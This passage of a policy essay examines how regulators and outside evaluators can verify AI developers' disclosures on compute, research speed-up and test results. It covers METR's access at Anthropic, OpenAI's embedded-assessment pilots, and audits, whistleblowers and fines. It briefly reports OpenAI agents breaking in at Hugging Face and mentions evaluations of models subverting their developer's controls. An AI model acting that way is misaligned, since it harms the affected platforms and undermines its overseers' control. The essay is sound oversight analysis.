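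| Who tests the model, with how much time and support | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Test results | Success rates by task for released models | The same for internal models | A chance to rerun the tests |
| Research compute | A band | Exact total, with chip-hours | Records of how the company used its chips |
| AI research speed-up | An estimate and its range | The method and main data | Raw data and staff interviews |

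The same fact, such as the date training will end, may need different treatment for each audience. Evaluators who know the date can have staff ready, which may even speed up the testing. But a rival could use it to guess when the product will launch and try to launch first.

Belfield suggests that a company publicly confirm that it meets its security commitments and tell only the government how. Keeping a large cluster's location secret protects it less, because satellites can see it. He adds that a one-gigawatt cluster would be too big to be worth using for anything except frontier training. That argument looks weaker now that OpenAI serves about a billion users, since serving them could also justify a cluster that large, but satellites can still see the sites.

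Companies that swap sensitive figures privately can also face problems under competition law. Belfield thinks they largely avoid these problems if they publish the figures or give them to a government.

However, a government can't rely on voluntary sharing. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A regulator with a legal right to the information wouldn't have needed Anthropic's consent.

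### Ranges, delays and ratios

When a developer reports its compute in bands, frequent reports can let a rival work out the figure more precisely than the band states it. Suppose its quarterly research compute grows fourfold a year, or about 1.4 times a quarter. If its quarterly report moves from the band of 1–2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to the band of 2–4 × 10²⁷, a rival who knows the growth rate can work out that the new figure is between 2 and 2.8 × 10²⁷. With yearly reports, the figure would move from the 1–2 band to the 4–8 band, and the rival would learn only the band.

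A developer could also combine bands with a delay, publishing the band immediately and the exact figure a year later, when rivals would have little use for it. Outsiders could then check whether the exact figure fell within the band.

Ratios can reveal growth without revealing size. If a new model took r times as much compute as one from m months earlier, the yearly growth factor is

r^(12/m)

A sixfold increase over 14 months is growth of 4.6× a year. OpenAI similarly scaled the compute axis of its GPT-4 chart so that GPT-4 equals 1. The chart would have become quite useful if OpenAI had placed its later models on the same scale.

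But if the total for any one model leaks, outsiders can use the chain of ratios to calculate all the others. Rounding errors also compound, so a 20% error in each ratio can become a factor of 2.1 after four models. A developer could make its growth look faster or slower by choosing a convenient earlier model, so the rule should specify which model to compare against. Regulators would still need the total, because a ratio can't show whether a run crossed a legal threshold or which of two companies used more compute.

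### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the best test so far of whether an evaluator can report on a capability trend from inside a company. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR received metrics on pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute for each area, scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa reports that this was more access than METR expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, so it couldn't rerun tests to check the scores.

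METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It disclosed both, because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, it couldn't discuss key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It could discuss the growth of Anthropic's benchmark index, METR's own guess at AI's share of the acceleration, and informal staff polls. Readers therefore got a fairly full account of the benchmark evidence but had to take much of the rest on trust. METR warned that they were relying on its judgment "much more than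 would be ideal".

Anthropic had a stronger case for some of these redactions than for others. A description of what limits its research would show rivals where to spend their money. An estimate of algorithmic progress shows rivals how much they could gain without showing them how to achieve it, and a forecast of a future model's scores reveals no method either. Anthropic could probably have let METR publish ranges for that estimate and forecast. However, METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information, so outsiders can't be sure that ranges would have been safe.

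Even so, METR had better terms for this assessment than for some of its earlier work. Under the newer terms, Anthropic can redact material but can't veto publication. When *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it didn't use the veto or redact anything. A company with a veto can allow favorable reviews and suppress the rest without outsiders knowing.

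Counting redactions isn't a good way to judge openness either. METR had no specific redactions to comment on when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, but the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarized. METR didn't review whether Anthropic should have left that evidence out. A rule that limited redactions without requiring specific contents would encourage companies to leave information out from the start.

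METR also depended on Anthropic in ways unrelated to payment. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that refuses payment still faces that pressure unless it has a legal right of access.

### OpenAI's terms for its assessors

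Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "employee level" access. On November 16 the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a pilot (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms don't meet Altman's commitment.

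The most detailed public terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and in Apollo Research's statements, including *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | How much AI speeds up research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
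| Unreleased models | Data about them, but no direct use | Selected models and training checkpoints | At least one model, but no published results about it |
| What the company can redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |
| What the evaluator can say about limits | Whether the company redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which access requests OpenAI refused and how restrictions affected the conclusions |

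Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. This is the worst of these restrictions for tracking capabilities, because OpenAI's most advanced model at any time may be internal-only. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside management will see them. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. METR's published terms with Anthropic included no comparable body to take disputes to. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides whether they get any further access they ask for.

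An unusual rule bars Apollo from publishing information from its conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from careless remarks by individual researchers, but it also lets the company block evidence that a candid employee provides. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. If OpenAI attests, readers get a formal statement they can hold the company to, which is better than an anonymous quotation.

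METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned it down, but it is awkward for Goodfire to assess a possible buyer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess.

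All four assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so they will add little to what outsiders know about OpenAI's training compute or the pace of its research. But they show that evaluators can work with models during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problem behind OpenAI agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who track capabilities also need early access, because a company may use a model for months before releasing it.

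### Whether the evidence itself should be public

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. She says that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, so outside investigators should act like scientists and produce evidence that others can interpret. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator such as METR, where she works, wasn't lying, but they wouldn't have to rely on its judgment on hard questions.

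She expects companies to learn from one another's published work, because sharing it privately is socially and legally difficult. Independent scientists could also join the discussion. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from faster development than company employees. Publishing the evidence would also let people judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

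*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) draws on Cotra's experience with METR's May 2026 report on four developers, which shows how limits on questions and access can cause problems. Every question in the questionnaire METR sent to each company had to have an obvious connection to misalignment, so METR couldn't ask a company to "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group within METR could discuss them. When METR could talk to more people, they raised considerations that the group had missed.

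A narrow questionnaire is a serious problem for capability forecasting, because nobody can ask about a new training method before knowing it exists. Ideally, she would let everyone see nearly everything AI researchers can see, apart from model weights and some other sensitive data. She admits this would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much of the US lead over China. In the meantime she accepts some redactions, and METR's own report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods without publishing its prompts or code.

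Cotra's argument is about the risk of losing control of AI, and her point about rivals learning from disclosures applies poorly to evidence about the speed of research. Everyone is safer if rivals copy a better way to monitor models, but copying a faster way to train them speeds up the race that worries her. Anthropic gave roughly this reason for its redactions. According to Brinsa, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details could show other labs how to go faster. Cotra's points about outside scientists and friendly evaluators still apply because neither depends on rivals learning anything.

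Anthropic's reply is much less convincing when the audience isn't a rival. On November 27, a committee of the UK House of Commons asked for METR's full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused on December 4, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

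The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He argued that a reason not to publish the report doesn't justify refusing the committee a confidential copy, and he asked for one by December 11. His reasoning is sound, but the copy would stay confidential only if the committee protected it. A Commons committee can decide to publish evidence it receives, and it has less experience of guarding trade secrets than a specialist regulator. Anthropic could let members read the report on its premises, or have an agreed expert read it for them. In the United States, Mowshowitz has endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

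Putting an expiry date on redactions would narrow the disagreement. Anthropic's forecasts for its next model will be of little use to a rival once that model has been on sale for six months, but outsiders could still use them to check how well the company predicts its own progress. Redactions could lapse after a year unless the developer persuades a regulator to renew them, for example because they cover details of a training method that rivals still haven't discovered.

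### Checking compute against electricity and spending

Belfield suggests comparing a training run's length, compute, data and expected capability, which should be roughly in proportion. If they aren't, the regulator has a reason to ask questions. But the developer supplies all four figures and could adjust them to match. Electricity use and spending are better evidence because power companies and cloud providers keep their own records.

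Suppose a developer that uses only H100 chips reports these figures for a 90-day quarter:

- 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of research compute
- 432 million chip-hours for research
- 216 million chip-hours for serving customers

The research figures fit together. Given the H100's 16-bit peak speed, the implied utilization is

5.4 × 10²⁶ ÷ (432 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹²) = 35%

which is perfectly ordinary. The regulator then compares the total of 648 million chip-hours with the electricity meters and the cloud bills. It assumes that each chip uses 1.74 kilowatts (the usual 1,450 watts plus 20% for cooling) and costs $2 an hour.

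| Record | Expected for 648 million chip-hours | Actual | Chip-hours implied by the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1,130 gigawatt-hours | 1,900 gigawatt-hours | 1,090 million |
| Spending | $1.3 billion | $2.2 billion | 1,100 million |

About 445 million chip-hours are unaccounted for, more than the developer reported using for research. If they all went to research at 35% utilization, the developer's research compute was 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the reported figure. If the chips were generating text for research at 10% utilization, research compute was about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

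Either record could be misleading by itself. A price of $3.40 an hour would explain the spending, and very inefficient cooling would explain the electricity, but the two records are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount. Idle chips wouldn't explain the gap well either, because they cost as much to rent but use less power. The developer might have rented chips to another company, or used them to generate training data and counted that work as neither research nor serving customers. The regulator could settle the question by requiring a list of uses that adds up to the whole fleet.

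An outside observer might also notice this gap. The reported chips would need about 520 megawatts, but the meters show an average of 880, about 1.7 times as much. Most of Epoch AI's power estimates are accurate to within a factor of 1.4. But the observer would have to know about all the developer's sites and who was using them, which is rarely possible.

The check wouldn't catch the developer if it had reported 100 million chip-hours of research as serving customers, because the total would be unchanged and both records would match. It also wouldn't catch a false claim of 20% utilization, which would reduce the developer's reported research compute to 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP without changing the chip-hours. To catch either of these, somebody has to look at what the chips were doing.

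### Auditors, signatures, whistleblowers and fines

An auditor could pick random jobs from the records of the software that assigns work to chips, then ask who ran each job and why. This would catch a developer that labels research as customer service, if the records are complete and the auditor is willing to object. Auditors who depend on a client's money may be unwilling. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and collapsed the next year after an accounting scandal.

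Even an auditor that refuses payment depends on the developer's consent if the audit is voluntary, so Anthropic could still end METR's check of how the company divides its compute. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, but they won't verify compute totals unless the state also requires developers to report those totals.

A law can make executives personally responsible for the figures. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of a US public company must certify its quarterly accounts, and knowingly certifying false ones is a crime. This leaves a large loophole, because prosecutors must prove that the executive knew the accounts were false. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, although five of its former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty in the same fraud. An AI rule should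 therefore also require a signature from whoever runs the developer's computing, because that person can't plausibly claim not to know how many chips the developer used.

Employees may know that a figure is false long before an auditor does. California's SB 53 protects employees who report violations or serious dangers, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training runs would be one of the first to notice a false compute total, but might not qualify. And since the law doesn't require a compute total, a false one might not violate it. Whistleblower protection works better when the law requires a specific number, because an employee can then point to a clear breach.

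Confidential reporting can still fail if only a few people know a number, since the company could easily guess who reported it. A regulator could reduce this risk by running routine audits, so that an inspection doesn't reveal that somebody has complained.

Fines deter a company only if

chance of being caught × fine > gain from the false report

If secrecy is worth $50 million to a developer and the chance of being caught is 10%, the fine has to exceed $500 million to deter a violation. At the same 10% chance, California's maximum fine of $1 million would deter only violations worth less than $100,000. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion, enough to deter a gain of up to $150 million. Very large fines can make companies reluctant to admit honest mistakes, so a rule should let them correct a figure without penalty before an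 investigation begins.

### Tests that developers leave out or never run

An evaluator with access to the model can check a developer's reported test scores by rerunning a random sample of tasks. If the developer has falsified 10 of 100 results, rerunning 20 of the tasks gives a 90% chance of including at least one false result. A single mismatch is weak evidence of falsification because a model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, but repeated attempts would usually show whether the reported result was false.

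Rerunning the tests a developer reported doesn't reveal the ones it left out. The developer could run ten tests and report only the six that suit it, or test an early version of a model and leave the stronger version untested. A rule can prevent most of this by fixing the tests in advance and letting the evaluator choose which version to test. The developer would also have to keep a log of every test it ran.

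Requiring a developer to report what it knows gives it a reason not to collect the information. It can stop surveying its staff, or keep using a test that its models have already mastered and truthfully report no further gains. Whistleblowers and auditors can't do much about this, because the developer has no hidden figures for them to find.

The form could at least let developers answer "not measured" explicitly and require them to give a reason. Blank fields are risky because people fill them with their own assumptions, as Anthropic did when it counted a missing survey answer as negative. Apollo plans to list the questions it couldn't assess at OpenAI, and developers could do the same in their own reports. If a developer gave the same "not measured" answer two quarters in a row, the regulator could send an evaluator to make the measurement and charge the developer for it.
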